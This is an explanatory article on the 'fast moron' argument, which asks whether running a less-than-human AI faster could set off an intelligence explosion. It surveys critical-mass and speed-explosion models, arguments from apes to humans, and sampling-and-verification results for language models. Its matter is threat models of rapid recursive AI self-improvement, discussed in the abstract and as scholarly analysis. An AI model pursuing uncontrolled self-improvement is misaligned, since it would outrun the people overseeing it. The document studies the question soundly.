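# Does speeding up a less-than-human AI bring faster progress or only faster error? The "fast moron" argument

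## What is the "fast moron" argument?

The "fast moron" argument is an objection to the prediction, made by some writers, that artificial intelligence (AI) could rapidly improve itself from roughly human ability to something far beyond it. According to the argument, running a less-than-human AI a hundred times faster would produce a hundred times as much work of the same standard, mistakes included, without making the machine any better at judging which parts are good. Research depends on telling good ideas from bad ones, so on this view a fast machine with poor judgement could not set off the predicted rise in ability.

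That prediction goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity, including machine design, could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The term now covers any feedback loop in which AI improves AI and each improvement makes the next come sooner. People disagree about how long takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, would take. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's reasoning in the book *Superintelligence* (2014) implies minutes to years. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that forecasts of very fast self-improvement rest on growth assumptions without enough support. The fast moron argument is narrower.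 It denies only that speed can make up for missing ability, so someone who accepts it can still believe that a sufficiently able AI would set off an explosion.

The name is informal and has no known originator. Psychologists once used "moron" as a clinical category for people with mild intellectual disability, but the word now survives only as an insult. The name's nearest forerunner in computing comes from the management writer Peter Drucker. In *The manager and the moron*, published in McKinsey Quarterly in 1967, he called the computer a "total moron" that could only say zero or one, though it could do so "awfully fast". Drucker meant this as praise of a sort, because a machine that only carries out orders forces the manager to work out what the orders should be: "The stupider the tool, the brighter the master has to be." In the argument about AI, no human fills the master's role, so the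 machine has to pick its own research questions and mark its own results.

### Speed, quality and judgement

Speed here means how much thinking of a fixed kind a system does per hour of ordinary time, counted in words or steps of reasoning. A chip's clock rate is a poor guide to it. A chip may tick a billion times a second, but a language model needs a long chain of operations to produce a single word. The post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* calls it sloppy to compare a graphics processor's clock rate with the firing rate of synapses and conclude that AIs think faster than people.

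Quality is how good a system's thinking is for a given amount of thinking, regardless of speed. Judgement, the ability to tell which ideas are correct or worth pursuing, is part of quality. *Superintelligence 5*, another guide from the same reading group, uses the analogy of a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes. A faster oven lets the baker make more cakes but doesn't improve a bad recipe.

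The words "at a given amount of thinking" matter because in practice speed can look very much like quality. The Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, gives candidates six hours. A candidate who thought a hundred times faster would in effect have 600 hours, or 25 full days, and would almost certainly score higher. By the definitions above, only the amount of thinking would have changed, but an examiner reading the script could not tell that from an increase in quality. The computer scientist John Storrs Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, grants that at least some of the difference in IQ between people is simply a difference in speed. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, stipulates that an increase in speed, with no other relevant change, does not count as an increase in intelligence. That is a reasonable way to set up the question, but it does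 not show that extra speed never leads to better answers.

### The premises

With those terms fixed, the argument runs:

1. Speeding up an AI multiplies what it produces in a given time.
2. Speeding it up changes neither the share of its ideas that are correct nor its ability to recognise the correct ones.
3. Progress in AI research needs both a supply of ideas and the ability to recognise the correct ones.
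4. A sub-human AI lacks the judgement that AI research needs.
5. Therefore, speeding up a sub-human AI does not start an intelligence explosion.

It is easy to leave the fourth line unstated, since the word "moron" already contains it.

Invented numbers can illustrate the first two premises. Suppose an AI comes up with 100 research ideas a week, of which 5 are correct. It checks its own ideas poorly, accepting 60 percent of the correct ones and 20 percent of the wrong ones. Each week it therefore accepts 3 correct ideas and 19 wrong ones, so about 14 percent of the ideas it accepts are correct. If it runs a hundred times faster, it accepts 300 correct ideas and 1,900 wrong ones a week, and the share is still about 14 percent.

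The machine has found a hundred times as many correct ideas as before, but whether this counts as faster progress or faster error depends on what happens next. If a quick and reliable test can sort the 2,200 accepted ideas, the extra speed has been very useful. If sorting them takes a month of a large computer's time for each idea, or if the machine starts basing next week's work on this week's mistakes, the 300 correct ideas may never be of use to anyone.

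The claim that research "needs both" is also ambiguous. It could mean that progress is something like speed multiplied by quality. A machine half as good as a human researcher but ten times as fast would then do five times as much research, and the objection to a fast takeoff would largely fail. Or it could mean that researchers whose judgement falls below some minimum contribute nothing, however fast they work. The conclusion follows only on the second reading, so anyone who uses the argument needs to give a reason to believe that such a minimum exists.

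The claim that speed leaves judgement unchanged is also weaker than it looks. It is plainly true of a system whose abilities are fixed, but a system that learns could use the extra time to practise, and one that learns how to learn could gain more from each hour of practice. This is the main reply to the whole "fast moron" argument.

In an undated exchange in the LessWrong thread *speed is the new intelligence*, one commenter imagined casting a "speed ×100" spell on a dumb person. The commenter argued that this would not produce a smart person, and that anyone whose thinking contains systematic mistakes would "only be making them faster". Another commenter recalled a line from the novel *Wyrm*, roughly that a dog with its thoughts sped up a hundredfold would take a hundredth of the time to decide to sniff you. One reply argued from engineering that you can get away with more mistakes if you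 can test and correct quickly. Its example was a set of robotic fingers that dribbled a ping-pong ball at very high speed, using fast cameras and crude feedback calculations.

The reply was that such a robot might win every ping-pong tournament and still be useless for anything else. More testing does not help someone who ignores the results, and a mind that never developed a decent theory of statistics would eventually draw wrong conclusions from the results it did look at. This seems right, and the disagreement comes from a difference in feedback. The robot needs no judgement to tell whether the ball stayed in the air, but the results of a research experiment usually need interpretation.

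### From Vinge's dog to Bostrom's superintelligences

The best-known precursor of the "fast moron" argument is a thought experiment about a dog by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993). In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge thought that people could not keep a superhuman machine confined. A person locked in a house by gaolers who think a million times more slowly would surely find a way out within some years of the prisoner's own time. Vinge called this sort of advantage "weak superhumanity", since it takes only a human-equivalent mind running faster. "Strong superhumanity" would be more than that. To suggest how much more, Vinge imagined a dog's mind sped up enormously and asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would ever amount to a single human insight.

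Vinge's essay predicts greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and a runaway to follow. It uses the dog to convey how far a strongly superhuman mind might stand above a human one. The fast moron argument applies the same comparison to the machines that would have to start the process. Vinge came close to this use of it when describing how the runaway might fail to happen. If the brain turns out to be far more powerful than most people supposed, or if machine thought is impossible, then engineers will never automate the design of new hardware. Machines will be fast, but their performance will level off without an intelligence explosion, leaving the world with "very powerful hardware, but without the ability to push it further".

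A few years later, Bostrom wrote on both sides of the dog example. The superintelligence entry in *FAQ* (Bostrom, 1998) states that no amount of speeding up would make a dog's brain equivalent to a human one, but warns that the line between weak and strong superintelligence may not be clear-cut. *Genius dogs* (Bostrom, 1997), a playful message to a mailing list, describes a way to get genius out of poodles. The proposal is to train twenty poodles to carry out the basic steps of a Turing machine, the simplest kind of general-purpose computer, by pushing with a paw in response to coloured lights. Their brains are then copied into a vast computer and run there. When a bored dog makes a mistake, the other nineteen outvote it. Together, the simulated dogs could execute a program for universal intelligence, or a simulation of a human genius's brain, and so perform feats of genius.

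The joke is a real objection to the dog example, because a fast enough dog can in principle compute anything that a genius can. But the poodles contribute only obedience and speed, and all of the intelligence comes from the program. Someone has to write that program first, which the dogs could not do, and Bostrom does not suggest that more speed would help them do it. This is the same point Drucker made about masters and tools. It narrows the fast moron argument to the claim that the moron cannot discover a better program, though it can run one that somebody else supplies.

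Hall applied the question to people instead of dogs. Hall argues that chimpanzees will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI, however long they work at it. Humans evidently can do science, but perhaps not all of them can. Hall estimates that a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140 and suggests that the average person may be just below the level at which a mind can keep improving itself without limit. This raises the question of whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 might "simply get a lot of work done", while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would improve itself in an exponential takeoff.

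Hall's own figures suggest how much "a lot of work" could be. If computing kept improving at its historical pace, then ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software would run a thousand times as fast as a person. It could take a college course in ten minutes and produce a human lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. Hall admits that it is hard to think of such a system without considering it more powerful than a human being, but insists on distinguishing a mind's speed from the limits on what it can learn.

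The numbers in Hall's question deserve little weight. As Hall says in a footnote, IQ tests measure skills that correlate with the ability to innovate, not the ability itself. Hall also matches an IQ of 140 to the roughly one percent of people who become scientists and engineers, but on the usual scale only about 0.4 percent of people score that high. Hall further argues that a single brilliant machine would not be enough, because individuals get stuck in their ways. In Hall's view, knowledge has kept growing because members of the scientific community try out different biases until one fits. Unlimited self-improvement could therefore begin only once there was a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, which is why Hall expects a slower takeoff.

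Most people now meet the distinction in the form Bostrom's 2014 book gave it. According to *Superintelligence 5*, the book describes three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human does but faster, a collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller intellects working together, and a quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot. The book also holds that each kind could eventually produce the others, so all three can reach the same achievements in the long run. The claim that speed can produce quality is compatible with the fast moron argument because a speed superintelligence starts as a human-level mind, and a dog's mind running at a million times normal speed would not count as any of the three kinds.

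### The speed explosion

The opposing idea is that gains in speed could produce further gains. Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and credits it to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. He quotes a version that Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on AI risk, published in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of work by chip designers, and human-level AIs take over as the designers. The first doubling takes them two years. They then run on the new chips, so they do the next two years' work in one year, and the two years' work after that in six months.

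| Doubling | Designers' speed during the work | Ordinary time needed | Total elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1× | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 2× | 1 year | 3 years |
| 3 | 4× | 6 months | 3.5 years |
| 4 | 8× | 3 months | 3.75 years |
| 10 | 512× | about 34 hours | 3.996 years |

The times form a geometric series, 2 + 1 + 0.5 + …, with the sum 2 / (1 − ½) = 4, so on paper infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers points out that physics sets limits, and argues only that the process might run until it reaches them. Yudkowsky later marked the 1996 article obsolete and stopped endorsing arguments from hardware trends.

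The designers at the bottom of the table are the same minds as those at the top, running on faster chips. Chalmers therefore treats the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion as logically independent, so either could happen without the other. They can also reinforce each other. If each generation of machines is twice as fast as the last and 10 percent more intelligent, then after seven generations, still within the four years, the machines are 128 times as fast and nearly twice as intelligent, assuming intelligence can be given a number at all. But speed alone does not produce the 10 percent gain in intelligence.

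Designers who are merely worse than humans at the job can finish the doublings in the same time if they start fast enough. Let W be the years of their own time that designers need for one doubling, and s their starting speed, with a human at 1. The doublings then take 2W/s years in all. For human-level designers, W is 2 and s is 1, which gives the four years. If worse designers need 200 years of their own time per doubling but start at a hundred times human speed, the total is 400/100, or four years again.

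If the designers cannot do the job at all, however, W has no value. The first doubling never happens, and the faster chips that later doublings depend on never get built, even if the machines start at a thousand or a million times human speed. Supporters of the speed explosion avoid this problem by assuming human-level AI from the start. The fast moron argument applies without that assumption, and it succeeds to the extent that sub-human designers are incapable and not just slow.

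The sum also depends on two other assumptions. The first is that every doubling takes the same amount of work as the last. If each takes 1.5 times as much, the total rises from four years to eight; if each takes twice as much, every doubling lasts two years and progress doesn't accelerate. The second is that the whole cycle speeds up along with the designers. If building each generation of chips also requires six months of factory time that faster thinking can't shorten, the doublings will never come less than six months apart. If either assumption fails, progress will be slower however good the machines' judgement is.

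### Sub-human at what?

So far, "sub-human" has implied that ability is a single ladder, with dogs, chimpanzees, average people and Einstein on successive rungs. That simplification was tolerable when the AIs were imaginary, but real systems have never fitted it. Vinge noted in 1993 that chess programs already beat almost all humans. In 2007, Hall expected the first human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, but programming turned out to be one of the first skilled jobs that AI systems learned to do well. Current systems are better than people at some skills and worse at others, so the question of whether they are above or below human level overall has no useful answer.

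A stupid system can win some contests by being fast. In *llms can be faster* (2025), the essayist Gwern gives the example of high-frequency trading, where a nanosecond's edge can take most of the trades. Another is AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft and could beat better strategists through its superhuman control of individual units. Gwern adds that a virus is very stupid but reproduces too fast for many of its adversaries. These examples don't refute the fast moron argument, whose conclusion is only that such a system will not start an intelligence explosion. But the argument gives no reason to think that a fast, stupid system would be harmless in a market or on a network.

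The argument applies only if an AI falls short in the abilities AI research requires, above all research taste, which is judgement in choosing questions and experiments and in reading results correctly. Other shortfalls may not matter. A system that cannot drive a truck or tell a good joke could still be excellent at designing training methods, so calling it sub-human would not help predict takeoff. But a system that writes code faster and better than any engineer might still choose experiments worse than a second-year doctoral student, and left to itself it would be a fast moron. If people chose the experiments and the system carried them out, its speed would be very useful, though the research could go no faster than those people could choose.

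## Is there a level of ability below which speed achieves nothing?

The fast moron argument depends on there being a minimum level of judgement, an idea older than the argument itself. Two founders of computing each described such a minimum around 1950. Later writers have placed it between apes and people, or between individual people and the scientific community. Others doubt that there is a single minimum.

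### Critical mass

Turing (1950) began from the objection that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. On this view, a machine given an idea responds and then falls silent, like a piano string struck by a hammer. Turing also compared the machine to a pile of uranium. A neutron entering a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing suggested that minds differ in the same way. Most human minds are "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to one leads, on average, to less than one idea in reply. A few are supercritical and may build a whole theory out of a single idea. Turing thought animal minds were very definitely subcritical, and asked whether anyone could make a supercritical machine.

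Turing gave no way of counting ideas, and classed the comparison among "recitations tending to produce belief" rather than convincing arguments. The components of 1950 machines already worked about a thousand times faster than the nerve cells they corresponded to, so Turing concluded that machines probably needed no more speed, and that the difficulty lay in writing the program.

The mathematician John von Neumann reached a similar idea from a puzzle about reproduction, in lectures given in December 1949 and published in 1966 as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. A machine that builds another machine must contain a complete description of it and rules for assembling it, so it seems that each generation must be simpler than the last. Yet living things have descended from much simpler ancestors. Von Neumann concluded that machines below a critical size can only build machines less complex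 than themselves, while above that size construction "can become explosive", with each machine building successors more complex than itself. He guessed that the critical size was in the millions of parts for machines made from a dozen or two kinds of simple part. Hall and others call this threshold the complexity barrier.

Von Neumann also showed how a machine might get over the barrier. The design has three devices: A builds any machine from a written description, B copies descriptions, and C controls the other two. When C receives a description, it has B make two copies, has A build the machine from one, and attaches the other to the new machine. Given a description of itself, the trio builds a complete copy, description included. If the description also includes another device, D, the trio builds a machine more complicated than itself. But the trio does not design D, which either a person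 or a random change adds to the description.

*The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* gives a later proof that building usually lowers a measure of reproductive capability from parent to offspring, and that there is a threshold above which this decline need not happen. Both results concern what a machine can build rather than what it can discover, so they are only distantly related to research. They do suggest that making a machine below the threshold work a thousand times faster would make its line of descendants die out a thousand times sooner.

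*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) argues formally that no single idealised machine, however able, can design a more intelligent one. The argument assumes that the designer knows its creation's code and knows that the creation's mathematical claims are true. Engineers who train a neural network have its code but no guarantee that its claims are true, so the argument does not cover how people now build AI. It also does not rule out that several designers could succeed by working together.

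### A simple model

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates what a threshold would mean for speed. Suppose each sound idea leads, on average, to m further sound ideas in the next round of research. One starting idea then yields 1 + m + m² + … ideas in all. If m is 0.8, the total is 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5, and a faster machine only reaches that total sooner. If m is 1.1, every round produces more than the one before, and a hundred rounds multiply the output per round by 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. Speed then matters a great deal, because those hundred rounds take a century at one round a year but only a month at 1,200 times that speed.

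| Further ideas per idea (m) | Total after 100 rounds | Total in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 64 | 100 |
| 1 | 101 | no limit |
| 1.1 | about 152,000 | no limit |

In practice, the threshold may be less sharp than the last column suggests. Over a hundred rounds, 0.99 and 1 give fairly similar results, and a machine at 0.99 would eventually turn every idea people gave it into a hundred. People can also keep supplying ideas. If researchers give a machine with m = 0.8 one new idea a week, the total settles at five sound ideas a week, including theirs. A faster machine would not raise that total, because it is limited by how often the researchers supply new ideas.

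The machine's judgement affects m. Suppose each sound idea suggests ten follow-ups, of which 20 percent are sound, and the machine recognises 40 percent of the sound ones. Then m is 10 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8. If better judgement lets it recognise 55 percent, m rises to 1.1. Speed can also raise m indirectly. A faster machine might consider fourteen follow-ups in the time it used to spend on ten, and m would then be 1.12 with no improvement in judgement. This works only if the extra follow-ups are as good as the first ten and the wrong ones do little harm.

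The value of m will also change over time. It may rise as a system learns or gets better tools or help from people, and fall as the easy ideas run out. If m starts at 1.1 and drops by 0.01 each round, the number of new ideas per round peaks at about 1.7 times its starting value and then declines. So starting above the threshold doesn't guarantee that a system will take off, and a system that starts below it may still take off later.

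*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses the same arithmetic to describe the first human-made critical fission reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 further neutrons, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down after 28 minutes. Growth was that slow because it depended on the 0.6 percent of neutrons that emerge late. If the other neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast. The delay between generations determined how fast the reaction grew, but it could grow only because each neutron led to more than one other on average.

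Fermi calculated that the pile would become critical between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium bricks, though no brick was critical alone. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy from uranium to minds. Still, if ideas spread roughly as a chain reaction does, a group of minds could pass a threshold that none of its members could pass alone.

### Chimpanzees and scientists

Hall claims that chimpanzees would never build an AI, however much time they had, because there are concepts that no chimpanzee can form. Hall accepts that people may also have a ceiling on what they can understand, since children learn quickly and then settle into a fairly fixed understanding of the world, and no human has gone through runaway self-improvement. But Hall sees no such ceiling for the scientific community. Individual scientists have limited memories, age and die, while the community keeps replacing its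 scientists and, from time to time, its theories. Anyone who can build one human-level machine can build a community of them, so Hall concludes that machines could also learn without limit.

Hall thinks people must differ from other apes in kind. Humans and chimpanzees have almost the same genes, yet about eight hours of human births would match the world's chimpanzee population. Neanderthals had brains about 10 percent larger than ours, but by Hall's account their technology stayed essentially the same for 100,000 years. The Neanderthal example is weaker because, as Hall notes, information about Neanderthals goes out of date quickly.

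In the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 5*, Hall applies this to AI. A person's IQ hardly changes over a lifetime, but scientific knowledge grows, and each innovation makes many scientists more effective. Hall concludes that a self-improving AI would look a lot like the scientific community, only faster. He suggests picturing a future with AI by taking the graph of knowledge as it would have risen without AI and changing the dates along the bottom. This is probably too simple, because faster thinking would speed up a mathematical proof more than a ten-year medical trial, so the order of discoveries would change as well as their dates.

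The Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* suggests that a human-level AI working alone would be slow rather than incapable. Hall supposes that 30,000 people working on AI improve it at the pace of Moore's law, the historical doubling of computing power every year or two. One machine of human ability would then add about 0.002 percent a year, and Hall says it would do much better to work as an accountant and buy new hardware with its salary. For 30,000 copies whose hardware and software both keep improving, Hall's upper bound is the equivalent of about 5 billion people after a decade. On the same figures, a single machine running 30,000 times as fast as a person would match the whole field if its extra hours were worth as much as other people's. Hall's worry that individuals get stuck in their ways is a reason to think they would be worth less.

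Yudkowsky is less sure how much of the gap between chimpanzees and humans comes from individual ability. There are far more humans than chimpanzees, and humans can pass on what they know in speech and writing, so we can't infer the power of one human brain from the moon landing. But Yudkowsky also points out that even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, they probably wouldn't understand linear algebra even in a million years. Accumulating knowledge seems to require both a way to share it and minds able to add to it.

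Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference in ability to better algorithms, or ways of using neurons. If extra thinking had been worth little to our ancestors, more efficient algorithms would have let their brains shrink and save energy. Their brains grew instead, which suggests that better algorithms made additional neurons more valuable. By the same reasoning, speed should be worth more to a machine with good judgement than to one with poor judgement.

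But Yudkowsky also raises a possibility that counts against the fast moron argument. If an AI design can already improve itself to some extent, vastly more computing power might take it over the threshold, just as adding more bricks did for the Chicago pile. He sees almost no way to estimate how likely this is.

### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch puts the line between animals and people and thinks nothing can be partly across it. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes the main passages from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had speculated that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answers that if the obstacle is speed or memory, computers can remove it, just as pencil and paper have helped for centuries. If the obstacle is something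 else, then Rees is claiming that part of the world is inexplicable, which Deutsch regards as an appeal to the supernatural. On this view, people can explain anything that anyone can explain. Deutsch expects a true AI to have the same ability and to acquire it in a single jump from something much less powerful.

In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast episode *David Deutsch*, Deutsch adds that even an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone changed it neuron by neuron. The ape lacks the program. In this strictest form of the fast moron argument, speed produces no explanations at all below the jump, and minds above it differ only in speed and memory, apart from what they know and want.

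Patel objected that animals seem to have at least a little creativity. A cat that has never seen another cat open a door may climb onto a countertop and jump at the handle, as if testing a theory. Deutsch replied that the cat's genes give it a very sophisticated program for coping with new surroundings, and that such a program can work without creating explanations.

Yudkowsky raises a more serious objection, similar to Bostrom's point about poodles. He argues that an immortal person with an endless paper tape could simulate a genius such as John von Neumann and still not understand linear algebra. An immortal mouse could run the same simulation, so the ability to run any program is weak evidence of what a mind can grasp in a reasonable time. This does not refute Deutsch's claim, which is about explanation as well as computation, but the part about explanation has much weaker support. Deutsch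 calls the idea that every AI would be a universal explainer a guess. A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* points out that the idea is also hard to test, because if no human could think of something, no human could offer it as a counterexample.

Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* records Deutsch's view that progress in AI is not progress towards this kind of mind. Current systems are hard to reconcile with that view, because they can write a working program and explain how it works, and then make a mistake that no competent person would make. This looks more like partial progress towards such a mind than no progress at all.

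### What speed adds to a capable mind

Even for a mind well above any threshold, the value of speed depends on what else the work requires. Yudkowsky treats speed as a way to fit more sequential steps into the same calendar time. Neurons fire about a hundred times a second, so a one-second thought can contain at most about a hundred sequential steps. A 2013 processor could carry out about 10¹⁴ in a day. Sequential steps matter because discoveries build on earlier discoveries, and extra people cannot always replace extra time. In 1999, Garry Kasparov won an internet chess game against a team in which about 5,000 people voted on a typical move. Yudkowsky cites this as evidence that people combine their thinking poorly, but it is weaker than it first seemed because Kasparov could read the team's discussions during the game.

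Thinking faster would help some fields much more than others. Mathematicians would benefit most, since hardly anything but thought limits their work. Yudkowsky suggests that astronomers who thought twice as fast would still be held back by limited telescope time. Because most laboratories shut down overnight, he infers that scientists' thinking, rather than their equipment, sets the pace in most areas of research. If machines took over the thinking, the equipment would become the bottleneck.

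Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, examines Chalmers's distinction between a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion by imagining simulated people in a simulated world. If a computer speeds up the people and their world together, they notice nothing and make the same decisions as before. If it speeds up only the people, they have longer to think about each observation, so their decisions should improve. But they also get less new information per hour of their own thinking, and Hutter suspects there is a limit to what they could do with it.

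Whether extra thinking helps also depends on the program, since some give better answers the longer they run and others level off short of the best answer. A perfect noughts and crosses player gains nothing from more thought, while no chess program can search every line to the end of the game. Hutter is confident that humans are more intelligent than dogs and not faster, but finds it hard to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence. The fast moron argument is unlikely to have a single threshold, because the same system may have reached the point where more thinking is useless in one task and be far from it in another.

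### Does the comparison with animals apply to AI?

Unlike a chimpanzee, a language model starts with a great deal of human knowledge, including textbooks, computer programs and records of which ideas worked. If Hall is right that it is the community's knowledge that improves itself, a machine trained on that knowledge has a large advantage over any ape. It may also pick up some judgement, since experts often explain in scientific writing why they think an idea is right or wrong.

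But having knowledge is different from adding to it. In the simple model, training supplies one very large initial stock of ideas. A system that received a million sound ideas and had m = 0.8 would produce four million more and then stop. That would be immensely useful, but it would not be an explosion, and running the system faster would only make it stop sooner. The outcome depends on m, the number of further sound ideas each new one leads to, and chimpanzees offer little guidance about its value for an AI.

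Chimpanzees are also a poor guide because evolution did not select for research ability. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* sets out the usual argument from apes, which is that humans became much more capable within a few million years of splitting from chimpanzees, so AI might leap ahead just as quickly. Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that slightly worse versions of a highly capable AI should come first because they are easier to build. He replies to the ape argument that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and only recently for anything like general reasoning. AI developers aim at useful abilities directly. A machine no more intelligent than a chimpanzee overall could therefore be much better at research than any chimpanzee.

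According to a comment on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, simple changes probably once made apes much better at accumulating culture, since humans did evolve. The question for AI is then whether developers would overlook such changes. If they try every simple improvement as it becomes available, m should rise past 1 gradually, and nobody would notice anything special when it did.

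Yudkowsky considers two possibilities for a machine less able than human programmers. It might do little better than chance, like a mouse trying to improve mice, so that people would have to make all the improvements until the machine could do real computer science. Or it might make up for its limited intelligence by trying many more changes, with each success improving its later searches. He guesses that an intelligence explosion would take much more than an improved compiler but significantly less than a fast machine version of John von Neumann working on many lines of research at once.

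Natural selection shows that a huge number of attempts can get results without foresight or understanding. It produced the human brain after between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ organisms had lived, by one estimate that Yudkowsky cites. This required no judgement because every organism faced a test in the world, and the ones that failed left no descendants.

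## When can many quick attempts make up for poor judgement?

Natural selection is an extreme case of generate-and-test, a method that produces many candidate answers and keeps those that pass a check. The verifier, which does the checking, can be a proof checker, a set of software tests, an experiment, another model or a person. The method suits a fast machine with poor judgement because the verifier can supply the judgement the machine lacks.

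In the simplest case, the machine attempts a single problem many times, starting afresh each time. The value of its speed then depends on coverage, which is the chance that at least one attempt is correct, and precision, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct.

### Coverage

If each attempt is correct with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Coverage, the probability that at least one attempt is correct, is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For a machine that gets a problem right once in a thousand attempts, coverage is 0.1 percent with one attempt, 63 percent with a thousand, and 99 percent with five thousand. If the machine runs a thousand times faster, it can make a thousand attempts in the time it used to need for one, and at least one of them will usually be correct.

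Language models show the same effect. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had models attempt each maths or programming problem up to 10,000 times, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. Gemma-2B, a small model, solved 0.02 percent of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt each and 7.1 percent with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real faults and requests from public software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 percent with one attempt and 56 percent with 250. The best system at the time solved 43 percent with a single attempt.

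An even smaller model, Pythia-160M, found the correct answer to 0.27 percent of a set of competition maths problems with one attempt at each, and 57 percent with 10,000. Luck probably explains part of that rise, since only the final answer was graded and 10,000 guesses will often include the right number by accident. Luck matters less for more capable models. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct answers to school maths problems from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model about fifty times larger, and found sound reasoning in over 90 percent of them.

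The share of problems solved at least once rises more slowly with repeated attempts than the formula for one problem suggests. If a model solves one problem once in ten attempts, another once in a thousand and a third once in a hundred thousand, a hundred attempts at each will almost certainly solve the first and probably neither of the others. Each further problem then takes about a hundred times as many attempts. The chance of never solving a given problem falls exponentially as attempts increase, but the average across problems improves only as a power law, in which each tenfold increase in attempts shrinks the shortfall by about the same factor. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses this kind of spread in difficulty to explain the difference.

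Some problems remain unsolved even after many attempts. Brown and colleagues tried eight models of the Pythia family on the competitive programming problems, and none solved a single one in 10,000 attempts, perhaps because their training had included too little code. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, call such cases blind spots. If p is exactly zero, coverage is zero however large k is. Over a set of problems, coverage approaches the share outside the blind spots, which may be well below 100 percent. In their experiment, eight attempts by the small model GPT-5.4 nano covered 79.0 percent of 500 software tasks, and sixteen attempts covered 79.2 percent.

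A run of failures cannot prove that a model has no chance of solving a problem. For *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI's 2025 analysis of a set of very hard maths problems, a researcher picked ten problems that OpenAI's GPT-5 had missed and had it try each of them 100 more times. It still solved none, after a total of 132 attempts at each. A problem with a one in a thousand chance of being solved on each attempt would remain unsolved after 132 attempts 88 percent of the time, so some of the ten may have been solvable. But the result does rule out the possibility that GPT-5 could have solved many more of the problems with another hundred tries.

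Epoch AI pooled runs from many models and estimated that the models of 2025 would together solve less than 70 percent of the problems, however many attempts they made. By June 2026, according to the company blog Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored about 87 percent on the main tiers of a corrected version of the benchmark and about 88 percent on the hardest tier. The corrections generally raised scores, so these figures are only roughly comparable with the earlier estimate. Still, better models seem to have solved problems that the older ones would have kept missing.

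### Precision

Coverage is of little use if you can't tell which attempt succeeded. Suppose a verifier passes 95 percent of right answers and 5 percent of wrong ones, and the machine is again right once in a thousand attempts. A million attempts then produce 1,000 right answers and 999,000 wrong ones. The verifier passes 950 of the right answers and 49,950 of the wrong ones, so under 2 percent of the answers it accepts are right.

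| Share of wrong answers that pass | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 950 | 100 | 90% |

If a fraction p of answers are right, and a verifier passes a fraction t of the right answers and a fraction f of the wrong ones, then precision, the fraction of passed answers that are right, is pt / (pt + (1 − p)f). The number of attempts does not appear in the formula, so making more of them does not change precision. When right answers are rare, f matters far more than t. If a verifier rejected half of the right answers, the machine would only need to make about twice as many attempts, which a fast machine can easily do.

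Speed can still raise precision if it is used for more checking. Suppose three verifiers each pass 95 percent of right answers and 5 percent of wrong ones, and their mistakes are independent. Accepting only the answers that all three pass keeps 86 percent of right answers and about one in 8,000 wrong ones, which raises precision from under 2 percent to about 87 percent. If all three make the same mistakes, however, the second and third don't improve precision.

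The usual ways of choosing an answer did badly in Brown and colleagues' experiments. On the competition maths problems, raising the number of attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 100 to 10,000 increased coverage from 82.9 to 98.44 percent. The team tried picking the most common answer, picking the one that a reward model (a model trained to score answers) rated highest, and combining the two. The largest improvement in success rate from any of these methods was from 40.50 to 41.41 percent. Picking the most common answer fails when the right one appears only a handful of times in 10,000 attempts.

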